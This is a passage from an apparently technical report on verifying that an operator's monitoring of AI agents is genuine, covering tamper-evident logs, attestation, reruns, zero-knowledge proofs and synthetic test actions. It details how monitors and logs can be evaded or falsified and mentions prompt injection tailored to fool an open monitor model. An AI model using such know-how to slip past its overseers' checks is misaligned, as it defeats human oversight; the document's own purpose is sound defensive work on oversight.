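A flag that is less than a day old and has no review yet is neither a pass nor a breach, so the verifier returns to it later.

*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) studies rules of this kind, in which one event must eventually follow another. It expresses them in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. The rule that a flag must lead to a review would be □(flag → ◇review), where □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually". This formula sets no deadline. The agreement needs its 24-hour limit because otherwise an operator with a growing backlog could always claim that the reviews were still to come.

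In the same work, Alamdari and colleagues warn against asking a language model to read the log and look for violations. In controlled tests, language models became markedly less accurate as the two events lay further apart and as the number of rules grew. When the models only identified individual events and a conventional algorithm checked the timing rules, even small models matched or beat the strongest models judging alone. The fields of a monitoring log already have fixed meanings, so a short program can do the whole check. A language model might still help judge whether a reviewer's written reasons make sense.

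The verifier must also be sure it has seen every record scoring 0.70 or more. The safest way is to take a copy of the whole log. Each record holds two commitments and a few numbers in roughly 100 bytes, so a day's records come to about 100 megabytes, excluding the actions themselves.

An operator that doesn't want to hand over every score can use Crosby and Wallach's Merkle aggregation. Each node in the tree stores the highest score below it, and the hashes cover these scores too. When the verifier asks for all records at 0.70 or above, the operator sends those records and leaves out every branch whose highest score is lower. For 5,000 flags among a million records, the response contains at most about 38,000 extra hashes, or 1.2 megabytes.

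This alternative has a weakness when the operator writes the records itself. In Crosby and Wallach's setting, outside clients submit events and can check that the log stored each one with the right figure. Here, the operator could label a record that scores 0.74 as 0.50, and the false label would go unnoticed until someone opened that record. If 3,000 records a day carried false labels, the verifier would need the 998 random checks calculated earlier to be reasonably sure of finding one. With a full copy, it would find all of them at once.

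As long as the software writes true records, the check catches several of the changes described in the previous section. A raised threshold, a later filter and a cap on flags all leave records with scores of 0.70 or above and no review. Flags that reviewers close unread are harder to catch because a review record exists, but the opening and closing times help. The day's 250 hours of review would take about 31 people working eight hours each. If the log contains only 12 reviewers' codes, they could have spent an average of at most 69 seconds on each flag in eight-hour shifts. An operator can falsify these times too, but must then keep them consistent with its staffing and payroll records.

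### Shifts in scores and flags

The verifier should also track the distribution of scores, because an operator that lowers scores before logging them leaves no unreviewed flags in the log. If the software subtracts 0.10 from every score, the number of records at 0.70 or above falls from 5,000 to 2,000 a day. If actions were independent, chance would rarely move the daily count by more than about 140. The real variation will be larger because agents produce long runs of similar actions, but a 60% fall would almost certainly exceed it. The parties should measure this variation before they decide what counts as a shift.

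Some kinds of rescaling are easier to detect in the log. Subtracting 0.10 from every score leaves none above 0.90. If an engineer replaces score/10 with (score − 1)/9, values such as 0.67 and 0.78 appear in a log that previously contained only tenths. A careful operator would avoid such signs and might also loosen the monitoring slowly. If flags fall by 2% a week, they go from 5,000 to 2,000 in about 45 weeks, and no single week looks unusual. The verifier should therefore compare each week with the period when the parties agreed the threshold, as well as with the week before.

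A shift can also have innocent causes. The agents may move to a different kind of work, or the operator may replace their model with one that behaves better or writes commands differently. One malfunctioning agent can add more than a thousand high scores in a day. The number of flags may also drop because the operator fixed the cause of false alarms. None of these requires the verifier's consent under the example agreement, which covers changes to the monitoring.

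A change in the mix of work can by itself have a large effect on the share of actions flagged. Suppose that agents that maintain servers take 10% of all actions and have 2.3% of their actions flagged, compared with 0.3% for all other agents. The overall rate is then the usual 0.5%. If the server agents' share of actions drops to 5%, the overall rate falls to 0.4%, which means 1,000 fewer flags a day even though the monitor hasn't changed.

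The verifier can distinguish this case from a change in the monitor by comparing scores over time within each type of agent. In the example, the rates within both groups stay the same and only the group sizes change. If the rates had fallen in every group from one hour to the next, a change in the monitor would be much more likely. The verifier can use such a shift only to decide what to investigate. It must then check whether the agreed monitor produced the logged scores, using the methods in the next section.

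### Actions that never entered the log

A hash tree makes later changes to its records detectable, but it does not reveal actions the operator never logged. Mih says that, for the proposed private log, witnessed tree heads do not establish that the operator logged everything it produced or that it has no second log. The verifier needs other evidence that the log is complete.

Sequence numbers are the simplest aid for detecting omitted records. The gateway, the program through which the agents reach their tools, should number each action before any other software decides whether to score it. An omitted record then leaves a gap in the sequence. If the logging software assigned numbers as it wrote records, an exempted action would never get a number and there would be no gap. Crashes leave gaps too, so the agreement should require the operator to fill each gap with a record that explains it.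 Sequence numbers can't be used to detect agents that reach their tools by some other route.

To find those, the verifier needs a count from someone other than the operator. If the agents run on another company's model, that company's bills show the number of calls. A cloud provider or code-hosting service also records what the agents did there. Comparing such totals would have exposed the gap in Anthropic's human-feedback traffic, as the previous section explained, and would also reveal whether a whole class of agents was exempt. In the example, the log would be missing 100,000 actions a day if the server agents bypassed it.

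Totals rarely match exactly, because one call to a model can lead to several actions or to none, and software repeats calls that fail. If the parties tolerate a 1% difference, 10,000 actions a day can go missing without raising an alarm, which is more than enough to hide the day's 20 harmful ones. An operator could also add fake records of harmless actions to make the totals match.

Matching individual actions works better than matching totals. The verifier picks random entries from an outside list, such as a hosting service's record of code changes it received from the operator's agents, and asks the operator for the log record and inclusion proof of each. If 10% of the actions on the list are missing from the log, 29 such checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one. The verifier must sample from the outside list because sampling from the log can reveal faulty records but not missing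 ones.

All this depends on an outside party having the list. If an operator trains its own model and runs it in its own data centre, no outside provider bills it for running the model, and its agents may work mostly on internal systems. The only counts may then come from other teams in the same company. Those counts would help uncover an accidental omission, but someone who deliberately left entries out of the log could leave them out of the counts too.

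### Giving only the gateway the power to act

Certificate Transparency handles completeness differently, by making unlogged certificates of little use rather than by checking that every certificate is in a log. Under the rules that Laurie and colleagues set out, a browser must reject any certificate that comes without a log's signed promise to include it. The log's operator must then add the certificate within a fixed time, and anyone who holds the promise can demand an inclusion proof.

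*Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026), a preprint from the company AlphaBitCore, applies a similar idea to AI agents. In this design, the agent has no passwords or keys and can only propose actions, which a gateway allows or denies. A separate component, the effector, carries out allowed actions and is the only one with the credentials to do so. A recorder writes and signs the log. The record of an action includes a reference to the gateway's decision and a hash of the change the action made.

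They show that such a log is complete under four conditions.

1. Within a declared boundary, nobody can make a lasting change without the effector's credentials.
2. Before each change, the effector sends a record to the recorder and waits for a signed receipt.
3. No other credentials in the system can make such changes.
4. Nobody has stolen or misused the recorder's signing key.

The first and third conditions ensure that every change passes through the effector. The second ensures that the effector has a receipt before it acts, and the fourth ensures that the receipt is genuine. So every change has a record that predates it. If the system crashes after recording an action but before taking it, the log may contain an action that never happened, but it will still contain every action that did happen.

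Logging adds little delay. In a prototype on one ordinary computer, it added about 2.7 milliseconds to each run. That was a 66% increase for a single tool call that took 4.1 milliseconds without the log, and a 4.4% increase for a batch of 50 calls in parallel. A language model used as a monitor would normally take far longer to read the action. The log also needs little storage, about 1.1 kilobytes for a compressed trace of eight events. But a verifier needs the material the agent read to re-examine an action, and keeping that material can multiply the storage by ten or a hundred.

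The prototype rejected every tampered trace in a test with 10,000 trials for each type of attack, and no untampered one. Rhodes and Kang themselves say that this confirms the mechanism and not its security. The attacks altered the log or added actions to it that lacked the gateway's approval. The program that checks the log can catch both, because the evidence is in front of it. It cannot catch an action that left no record, and Rhodes and Kang count such an action as a failure of their assumptions. Their formal result has the same structure. The chance that a forbidden action passes the checks is at most

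negligible + ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock.

The first term is the chance that someone breaks the signatures or hashes. The other three are the chances that an action goes unrecorded, that the record omits something the action depended on, and that the recorder's clock runs out of order. These three depend on how carefully the operator manages its credentials and software, so better cryptography does not reduce them.

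A greater difficulty for the verifier is that the operator owns both the gateway and the recorder, which Rhodes and Kang trusted when they designed their system against a misbehaving agent. The operator can issue a second set of credentials in a minute to agents that bypass the log, and the log would look the same. The design is very useful to an operator worried about its own agents, but a verifier that doubts the operator cannot assume that the four conditions hold.

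The design is much stronger when someone other than the operator controls the systems on which the agents act. If the verifier is a large customer and the agents work on its servers, for example, the customer can give a key only to the gateway and have its servers refuse any other key. It can also compare its own access records with the operator's log. If the operator lends the key to an unlogged agent, the customer's records will include actions that are missing from the log. A regulator overseeing agents on the operator's internal systems can't use these checks unless another company hosts those systems and agrees to enforce the single-key rule.

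The proof covers lasting changes, so an agent that only reads confidential files may leave no record unless the operator also routes reads through the gateway. The design also lacks a suspicion score. An operator would have to add one, either by having the gateway require a score before it allows an action or by requiring a score record soon after each action record.

### The privacy cost of opening records

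The verifier can do most of these checks without reading the actions themselves. It needs scores, decisions and times to match flags with reviews, and identifiers to match actions with an outside list. But it has to read the actions to check whether a score is right or whether a reviewer had good reason to dismiss a flag. Their content can include customers' data, source code and employees' messages, often from people who have no part in the agreement.

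Merkle trees limit how much of the log the operator has to reveal, because it can open one record and prove its place in the log with 640 bytes that reveal nothing about the others. A verifier that opens 299 random records a month out of 30 million reads one in 100,000. But the verifier will also want to open flagged actions, which are more likely to be sensitive and can each come with hours of transcript. The operator can reveal less by committing to each part of the transcript separately, with its own random number, and opening only the parts that the monitor relied on. The operator must not choose those parts alone, since a harmful action can look harmless without its context. Zero-knowledge proofs, discussed in the next section, could reduce the exposure further by establishing a fact about a score without revealing the action.

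The operator can also limit searches of the log. *Time-Scoped Searching of Encrypted Audit Logs* (2004) describes a log that stays encrypted while an investigator searches it with the owner's permission. The investigator learns nothing about the log beyond what the owner has permitted. In the example, the operator could let the verifier search one week's records after an incident. But the operator is the party under examination and would control these permissions, so the agreement would have to specify when it must grant a search.

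An operator will sometimes have a legal reason to refuse to open a record. If it may refuse 1% of requests without consequences, it can hide up to 1% of its records by refusing to open them, which in the example is twice the number of flags. The verifier could count each refusal as a failed check, or the parties could name a third person, bound to secrecy, to read the record and report only whether it is in order.

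Privacy law may also require the operator to delete content. The log holds only hashes, so erasing the content leaves it unchanged, as Mih points out. Afterwards, however, nobody can open the record. An operator could use deletion to get rid of awkward evidence, so the parties need a minimum storage period long enough for the verifier to draw its sample. When the records themselves must be deleted, Crosby and Wallach's aggregation method lets the operator prove that it deleted only those the agreed rule allowed.

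Even the tree heads reveal how busy the agents are, because they give the number of records. A company might regard that as a trade secret. Mih suggests that such operators could pad the log with dummy entries. In a monitoring agreement, however, the verifier compares the number of records with outside counts, so an operator could use the padding to make up for missing actions. If the parties allow padding, the operator should have to mark each dummy entry inside its commitment and open all the dummy entries to the verifier. The verifier would then know the true count, but the witnesses would not.

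## How can the verifier know that the agreed monitor produced the scores?

A tamper-evident log preserves false scores as well as true ones, so the verifier also needs evidence that the agreed monitor produced the scores. The verifier can have the operator's hardware confirm which program produced them, or it can compare the logged scores with new ones that the monitor produces for some of the recorded actions.

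### How remote attestation works

Remote attestation is a hardware-signed statement of which program a distant machine has loaded. It depends on a trusted execution environment (TEE), also called an enclave, which is an isolated area of a processor that shields its contents from the machine's owner. In the running example, attestation would work as follows.

1. The operator gives the verifier the source code of the monitoring program and exact instructions for building it. The verifier builds the program itself and calculates the measurement m, a hash of the finished program.
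2. The operator loads the program into the enclave. The processor hashes what it loads and keeps the result where neither the operator nor the program can alter it.
3. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
4. The program reads an action x and produces a result r, which contains the score, the threshold and the decision. It then computes d = H(x ‖ r), a hash of the two together.
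5. The processor signs m, the nonce and d with a key that the operator cannot read. A chain of certificates links this key to the processor's manufacturer or to the cloud provider.
6. The verifier checks the signature and compares m with its own value, the nonce with the one it sent, and d with the record in the log.

Step 1 requires a reproducible build, meaning that the same source code always produces exactly the same file. Many build tools insert the date or a folder name into the file, and changing a single byte changes the measurement. The verifier could not then tell a harmless difference from a new threshold.

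The nonce prevents the operator from reusing a statement that the processor signed before the operator changed the program. The value d prevents the operator from running the agreed program on one action and attaching the result to another. The verifier can check d without reading the action, because the program can itself compute the commitment to the action and use it as x. The verifier then compares x with the commitment in the log.

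*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a valid statement as evidence that the machine launched with the approved software in a genuine TEE. But the measurement stays the same if someone later exploits a bug to take control of the running program, so the program should be small enough for the verifier to read in full.

### The threshold must be part of the measurement

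Suppose the monitoring program reads its threshold from a settings file when it starts. The operator changes the threshold in the file from 0.70 to 0.80 and restarts the program. The processor measures the same program and signs the same measurement m, so the verifier's comparison succeeds even though the monitor now raises 3,000 fewer flags a day.

The simplest remedy is to write 0.70 into the source code, so that a program with 0.80 has a different measurement. But every change to the threshold, including an emergency one, then requires a new build and a new comparison.

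A more flexible remedy is a signed configuration. The measured program contains the public keys of the operator and the verifier, and it will not start without a settings file that both have signed. The file needs an expiry date. Suppose the parties agreed to a threshold of 0.80 for one week in March, while reviewers cleared a backlog. Without an expiry date, the operator could load the March file again in June, and both signatures would still be valid.

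The comparison with the threshold must also happen inside the enclave. If the enclave only returns a score and ordinary software decides whether to flag the action, the attestation covers the score but not the decision. Scores must also be converted inside the enclave. If the code that divides the monitor's answer by 10 is there, an engineer who replaces it with (score − 1)/9 changes the measurement, and the verifier will ask why. The new measurement won't show whether monitoring has become looser, so the verifier has to read the changed code.

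The monitor's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, can be too large to load into protected memory at once. An operator could then present the right weights when the program starts and replace them afterwards. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a program that detects such changes by checking such data against a committed hash each time it reads them. The resulting attestation ties together the weights, prompt, input and output. A regulator can check it by verifying the signature and recomputing the hashes.

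### An attested guardrail for agents

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a working system of this kind. A guardrail is a program that checks an agent's messages or tool calls against safety rules, much as a monitor does. Their system is meant to protect users from a developer who advertises a guardrail but skips it or runs an altered version.

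In this design, an open-source program contains the guardrail and controls all of the agent's inputs and outputs. The processor measures this program before the developer loads the agent, which stays secret and outside the measurement. A user who receives an answer can ask for the signed statement and check it against the published code. The developer must not be able to use the agent to run commands inside the enclave, because those commands could bypass the guardrail without changing the measurement. An operator of many agents could avoid this problem by keeping the agents out of the monitor's enclave.

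Jin and colleagues tested the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They changed a line of the guardrail's code ten times, and the measurement exposed the change each time. They also altered the signed statement 100 times and the agent's answer 100 times, and the checks caught every alteration. These results confirm that they had connected the parts correctly, but provide little evidence about how the system would fare against a determined attacker. Any sound hash function would expose such changes, and a determined attacker would target the enclave or bugs in the program instead.

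Guardrail checks and answers were 25% to 38% slower in the enclave. The enclave also cost 18.5 times as much per hour, about 19 cents instead of one, mainly because the whole program has to fit in memory and so needs a larger machine. That is less than five dollars a day, a small expense for an operator that pays for 250 hours of review a day. But these prices don't cover a machine for the monitor itself, because Jin and colleagues didn't run a language model in the enclave.

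Signing took another 98 milliseconds per statement, so one enclave would need 27 hours to sign a day's million scores individually. Having the enclave build the log's hash tree and sign each new root would be more practical. A new root every ten minutes would require 144 signatures a day.

A more serious limitation is that the guardrail's model ran outside the enclave. The program in the enclave sent each text to Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, through an outside company's programming interface. The enclave could attest that it had called the agreed service and what answer it received, but not which model had produced that answer. If the service had switched to a cheaper model, the enclave's measurement would have stayed the same. Jin and colleagues leave it to the user to decide whether to trust the service. In the running example, this arrangement would be worthless if the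 operator hosted the monitor on its own ordinary servers and put only the calling program in an enclave, because the operator could still produce any score it liked.

Putting the model inside the enclave solves this but may restrict the choice of model. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes a design in which an AI auditor answers yes-or-no questions about private data. The auditor can use small open models entirely within the TEE, or call a leading model outside it when the questions need more complex reasoning. Calling the outside model exposes some of the private data to its provider. An operator could avoid this trade-off by using newer graphics processors that have their own TEEs, but the verifier would then have to trust that hardware as well.

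The guardrail in the experiment, Llama Guard 3, found only 54% of the unsafe content in a set of real chatbot conversations, and 41% of the items it marked as unsafe were harmless. The signed statement's validity does not depend on the guardrail's accuracy, so Jin and colleagues warn against advertising their system as proof of safety.

A verifier can narrow this gap by attesting the test as well as the daily operation. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues) runs safety benchmarks inside a TEE and lets users verify that they are dealing with the model that passed. The parties in the running example could do the same with the reference set. The enclave would report that the program with measurement m caught 90% of the harmful transcripts at a threshold of 0.70, and later statements with the same m would show that the operator was still running that program. The operator would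 never see the reference set, so it could not tune the monitor to those transcripts.

### Plans that both parties sign

*Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, a workshop paper from the machine learning conference ICML, applies joint signatures to conversation monitoring. An AI company reads its customers' chats for signs of misuse, but a customer cannot tell whether the company is also looking for other things, such as political views. In the proposed protocol, the company and the customer both sign a Plan that fixes what the company may look for. An open-source language model then carries out the Plan inside an attested TEE. The model never evaluates a query outside the Plan, and any change to the Plan needs new signatures from both parties.

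The protocol protects customers from too much monitoring. The paper doesn't test using it to prevent too little monitoring, but much of the design also applies to that use. The operator and the verifier could sign a Plan that names the monitor, the prompt, the conversion of scores and the threshold. The operator could not then change the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 without the verifier's signature.

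The extension has a weakness that the original lacks. The original protects customers by blocking unauthorised queries, which an enclave can do by itself. The extension protects a verifier against loose monitoring only if the operator keeps sending actions to the enclave, and an enclave cannot force the operator to do that.

*auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* describes the same approach more fully and comes with a prototype. The two parties sign the exact text of every piece of code, and each step that uses a language model names a specific open model. The developers publish the program's image and its hash, so an outsider can compare them with what the enclave reports. The prototype runs complete examples in a real TEE, but it isn't ready for use. Anyone can sign in as both parties, and nobody with a real interest in breaking the protections has tried to.

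The post also considers prompt injection, text written to manipulate the model that reads it. Because the model is open, a dishonest party can try out such text on its own copy until it works. The post suggests that the Plan authorise several models and let the enclave choose one at random, so that the text would have to fool all of them. A threshold agreement would then need a separate threshold for each model, since the same action can score 0.75 with one and 0.60 with another.

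All of these designs depend on hardware. TEEs have known weaknesses against people with physical access to the machine, and an operator with its own data centre has that access.

### Running the monitor again

A verifier that doesn't want to rely on the operator's hardware can draw a random sample of records after the operator has committed to them. The operator opens the sampled records, and the verifier runs the agreed monitor on their transcripts and compares the resulting scores with the logged ones. If the operator falsified the 3,000 scores a day that fell between 0.70 and 0.80, the verifier needs 998 reruns for a 95% chance of including at least one of them, as in the earlier calculation.

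The verifier can often use fewer reruns by sampling more heavily just below the threshold. Suppose the operator subtracted 0.10 from only the 3,000 scores between 0.70 and 0.80, and the log now has 10,000 records between 0.60 and 0.70, including those 3,000. Rerunning the monitor on nine random records from this group would give the verifier a 96% chance of finding at least one altered score. An operator that expected this could log the false scores as 0.10 instead, so the verifier should still draw part of its sample from the whole log.

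Reruns are cheap. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) put the price of running a language model at a few dollars per million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. At about 4,000 tokens per transcript and $3 per million tokens, 998 reruns would cost about $12. Long agent sessions could cost many times more, but still far less than a day's human review.

The harder problem is that two runs of the same model on the same input can give different results even when the operator is honest. Computers round numbers after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). The order of the additions depends on the type of processor and on what else the server is doing. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large model received the same input 1,000 times and produced 80 different outputs, even though it was set to choose the most likely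 token at every step.

Suppose the log shows a score of 0.699 and no flag, but the verifier's rerun gives 0.701, which is over the threshold. Suppose also that when the parties made the agreement, they scored the same transcripts repeatedly on approved machines to measure the noise, and found that the difference between two honest runs has a standard deviation of 0.002. A difference of 0.002 or more would then occur by chance in about a third of cases, so the rerun is no evidence of a breach. If the rerun had given 0.750, the difference would be more than 25 standard deviations, which noise could not explain.

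The agreement should therefore let the logged score decide whether an action needs a flag, and use the rerun only to test whether the logged score is genuine. The parties might accept differences of up to 0.006, which is three standard deviations. If the noise follows a normal distribution, about three of 998 reruns of genuine scores will fall outside that range. A few failures therefore don't prove that the logged scores are false, and the parties have to agree in advance how many should start an investigation.

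Such a tolerance lets a dishonest operator cheat only slightly. If it subtracted 0.001 from every score, nearly all the individual checks would pass. But the average difference over 998 reruns would also be about 0.001, and chance would rarely move that average by more than 0.00013. The operator would do better to alter only scores between 0.700 and 0.702, recording them as 0.699. If the 3,000 actions a day that score between 0.70 and 0.80 are spread evenly, this would affect 60 of them, and the operator would miss one more harmful action about every 17 days, compared with three a day at a threshold of 0.80.

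The parties can also remove the noise. Karvonen and colleagues explain that special software can make a model produce identical results every time on the same type of hardware, so the verifier can just check that the results match. They expect companies with several types of processor to need statistical checks anyway. A monitor that a single operator runs for a single purpose suits exact checks well, as long as the agreement fixes the hardware and software.

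### Checking a written assessment

Noise is a bigger problem for the many monitors that write an assessment before giving a whole-number score. If the operator's run and the verifier's run choose the same token 98% of the time, a 200-token assessment has only about a 2% chance of matching exactly. Once the texts differ, the scores may differ too, and scores of 6 and 7 fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

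Karvonen and colleagues avoid this by checking the operator's text instead of generating new text. The verifier gives the agreed model the recorded text and calculates, for each position, which token the model would have chosen given the preceding tokens. This is also faster than generating text, because the model can process all the positions together.

To choose a token, the software takes the model's value for each candidate, adds a random number scaled by a setting called the temperature, and selects the candidate with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, so a verifier that knows the seed can reproduce them. For the operator's token t and the verifier's preferred token v, the method measures the gap

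δ = (ℓ_v + T·g_v) − (ℓ_t + T·g_t),

where ℓ is the model's value for a token, T is the temperature and g is the random number. If both choose the same token, the gap is zero. Suppose the operator's record ends in 6, and the verifier calculates totals of 12.31 for 7 and 12.28 for 6. A gap of 0.03 could easily be noise. If the total for 6 were 9.10, the gap would be 3.21, and the agreed monitor almost certainly did not write that 6.

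In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched between honest runs. Averaging the gaps was enough to detect within 300 tokens that a provider had substituted a compressed version of the model. Smaller changes took thousands of tokens to detect, which a sample of 998 assessments would easily supply. But an average works best when the wrong model generated the whole text. If the operator runs the right monitor and changes only the final score, one large gap among 200 small ones may hardly affect the average. The verifier should therefore check the score separately in every sampled record.

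The operator must not choose the seed. If the monitor would score an action 7 or higher in three runs out of four, an operator that can try ten seeds has a 94% chance of finding one that gives a score below 7, and the record would pass every check. The parties can prevent this by calculating the seed from the record's sequence number and a secret that the verifier reveals only after the operator has committed to the action. They can also set the temperature to zero, which makes the seed irrelevant.

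*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's internal values instead of its words. For every 32 tokens, the operator stores a 258-byte record of the 128 largest values in the model's last layer. An operator running a million assessments a day, each 300 tokens long, would store about 2.4 gigabytes a day. The verifier runs the model on the same text and compares the values, allowing for small differences.

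In Ong and colleagues' tests on several types of processor, at most 28 of the 128 values had a different order of magnitude when the model and prompt were right. At least 67 did when they added hidden instructions to the prompt, such as a short one to praise tacos. The limit for a valid record was 38, so the method made no errors in these tests. They caution that small changes to a prompt or slight retraining are much harder to detect. An operator that wanted a more lenient monitor might need only a small change like these.

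The method also doesn't show that the model chose the score. As Karvonen and colleagues point out, matching internal values only show that the model read the text. An operator could change the final score from 7 to 6, run the agreed monitor over the altered text and store the resulting values, which would pass. The records are therefore useful evidence of which model and prompt the operator used, but the verifier still has to check the choice of the final number.

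Whichever method the verifier uses, someone needs both the monitor's weights and the transcripts. A verifier can download an open model, but an operator may regard its own monitor as a trade secret, and the transcripts can contain customers' data. The parties could run the checks on a machine at the operator's premises that the verifier has inspected, or inside an enclave, which would again make the checks depend on hardware.

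### Proving that a hidden score is below 0.70

A zero-knowledge proof convinces the verifier that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Here the statement would be that some transcript matches the commitment in the log, and that the agreed monitor gives it a score below 0.70. The verifier would learn that the action needed no flag, but not what the action was or its exact score.

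Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, shows how to turn such a rule into arithmetic. Each condition becomes an expression that equals zero if the condition holds and is positive otherwise. If s is the score on a scale from 0 to 100 and M(a) is the monitor's result for action a, the rule becomes

(s − M(a))² + R(s) = 0,

where R(s) is 0 if s is below 70 and 1 if it isn't. Neither term can be negative, so the sum is zero only if both conditions hold. The prover then attaches a short cryptographic proof that the equation is satisfied. Gabbay adds that such a proof doesn't show that the parties chose the right rule.

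Checking that a number is below 70 takes almost no computation. Nearly all of the computation goes into proving M(a), which stands for the billions of calculations in a language model. Ong and colleagues estimated in 2025, based on an earlier system, that proving a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 23 days. That estimate assumed a separate proof for each token, so it overstates the time needed to prove a whole text at once.

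The cost is now much lower. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves a run of 4,096 tokens through a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, for 6.4 cents. Proving the run still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. At that rate, proving all of the day's million actions would cost $64,000 and keep about 1,070 processors busy all day. Proving a random sample of 998 actions would cost $64 and take one processor a little over a day.

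These proofs are about 135 megabytes each, so the daily sample would total about 140 gigabytes. Checking it would take one processor core more than five hours. Much smaller proofs exist for small models. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each part of a model separately, with proofs of a few kilobytes, but some of its times for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, are extrapolations.

*Sable* doesn't yet provide what the verifier needs, because its proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal secret weights, a number the sample above would reach in 20 days. The proofs also apply to a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. On a standard test, this version's most likely next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. The operator would have to use the whole-number version as its daily monitor, and the parties would have to set a new threshold for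 it.

Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights. According to Solberg, whose system competes with it, FlashProve handles a much larger model at about 111 tokens a second on one processor, with proofs of 18.8 megabytes. It normally proves only the one token that follows a text of 1,024 tokens, which would suit a monitor that answers with only a number. Proving a sample of 998 such texts would take about two and a half hours. But 1,024 tokens is too short for many agent transcripts, and Anthropic built the system to check the answers given to customers, who already know their own questions. A proof about a monitor would have to hide the transcript as well as the weights.

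FlashProve also protects the weights for only a limited number of batches. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) removes this limit by hiding the weights behind new random values in every proof, but it needs about 32 bytes of storage per model parameter, or about a terabyte for a model with 32 billion parameters.

### What the verifier has to trust

The table below compares the three approaches for an operator that keeps its transcripts private where the method allows. The costs are based on 4,096 tokens per transcript.

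| Method | What the verifier must trust | Who outside sees the transcripts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation of every score | The hardware maker or cloud provider, and the physical security of the machine | Nobody | 25–38% more delay in the experiment by Jin and colleagues |
| Rerun of 998 records | Its own computer and the agreed noise limits | The verifier | About $12 a day |
| Zero-knowledge proof for 998 records | The cryptography and the software that checks the proofs | Nobody | At least $64 a day at *Sable*'s prices, which do not include secrecy |

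The right choice depends on how much the parties distrust each other. Two companies that both rent machines from Amazon may be content to trust Amazon's attestation, but rival governments would not be. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND on agreements between states, concludes that security features built into AI chips could eventually give the clearest view of what the chips do, but that states may not trust the suppliers. Separate devices that copy the data passing between chips could work with existing hardware. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around both methods until researchers solve several technical problems.

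The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety organisation, proposes a design that avoids trusted chips as far as possible. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, devices on the network record what the operator's machines send and receive. The operator keeps the data, and the verifier gets only signed hashes of it. The verifier later picks a random part of the data, which the operator must enter into a secure evaluation environment. This environment reruns the work and releases only an answer in an agreed format. Both sides run the calculations redundantly and compare the results, so neither has to trust the other's processors. Zero-knowledge proofs would replace this arrangement if they became practical.

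For a monitor, the design would provide a record that doesn't come from the operator's logging software. If that software logged a score of 0.64 but the network device had recorded 0.74, the two hashes would not match. But the design is still only a proposal, and it requires physical monitoring of the equipment, which would be a heavy burden for an ordinary agreement between a company and its customer.

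A verifier with less at stake can combine attestation with a small number of reruns. Attestation covers every score the enclave produces, and the reruns test whether the enclave can be trusted. Suppose an attested record has a score of 0.64, and three reruns on other machines all give 0.74. Either someone has broken into the enclave, or the measured program has a fault that the verifier missed when reading it. The verifier can demand an explanation without first working out which it is.

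## What do synthetic test actions show about the threshold in force?

A verifier can test whether a harmful action would reach a human reviewer by inserting a harmless imitation of one, called a synthetic test action, into the operator's traffic and seeing whether anyone catches it. Attestation and reruns can't show this, although they can establish how the agreed monitor scored an action.

### One test from start to finish

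Suppose the verifier in the running example wants to know whether the pipeline would catch an agent that copies customer data to an outside server. The verifier writes the test itself, because the operator could otherwise choose actions it knows its monitor will flag. The verifier invents a session in which an agent is repairing a billing program and, halfway through, uploads a file of customer records. It runs the agreed monitor on the session several times and uses the average score, 0.75, as the test's reference score.

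The test has to be harmless even if every safeguard fails. The customers in the file don't exist, the agent's password opens nothing else, and the receiving server belongs to the verifier. If the monitor only reads transcripts after the fact, the verifier can submit a written transcript without running any commands. That is safer but easier to recognise as a test, because the billing system's records would show no repair.

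The test should enter at the gateway, from an account that looks like any other, and take the next sequence number in the log. A test sent straight to the monitor would skip the earlier routing and sampling, so it could not show that the operator had exempted some agents. A script can replace the agent so that the session goes as planned. Someone at the operator usually has to set up the account, but that person need not know when the tests will run or what they contain, and reviewers know only that some flags come from tests.

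A reviewer who sees a flag showing customer data leaving the company may want to shut down the billing system. Before shutting it down, the reviewer should log a verdict on the flag and then ask the verifier whether the flag was a test. The verifier must be reachable at all hours. If reviewers could ask before logging a verdict, they would soon ask about every alarming flag and read only the real ones with care.

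After the 24-hour review deadline, the verifier reveals the test, whether or not anyone caught it. The operator keeps the original record in the log and adds a second one marking the action as a test. The operator also leaves the test out of the incident statistics and the false-positive budget, and deletes the fake file and password. The verifier must confirm each of these marks, because an operator could otherwise keep a real incident out of the statistics by marking it as a test.

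### Threat image projection at airports

Airports test baggage screeners in much the same way, using threat image projection. The X-ray machine adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed four years of such tests at a European airport, where the machines were set to add a threat image to 2.9% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was a projection. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added image, in case it also contains a real weapon. Otherwise, staff inspect the bag further.

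An outside party can supply the tests. QinetiQ, a British defence contractor, has supported the UK's national aviation security programme for more than 20 years. Its *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* describes how it creates and manages test images for cabin baggage under that programme.

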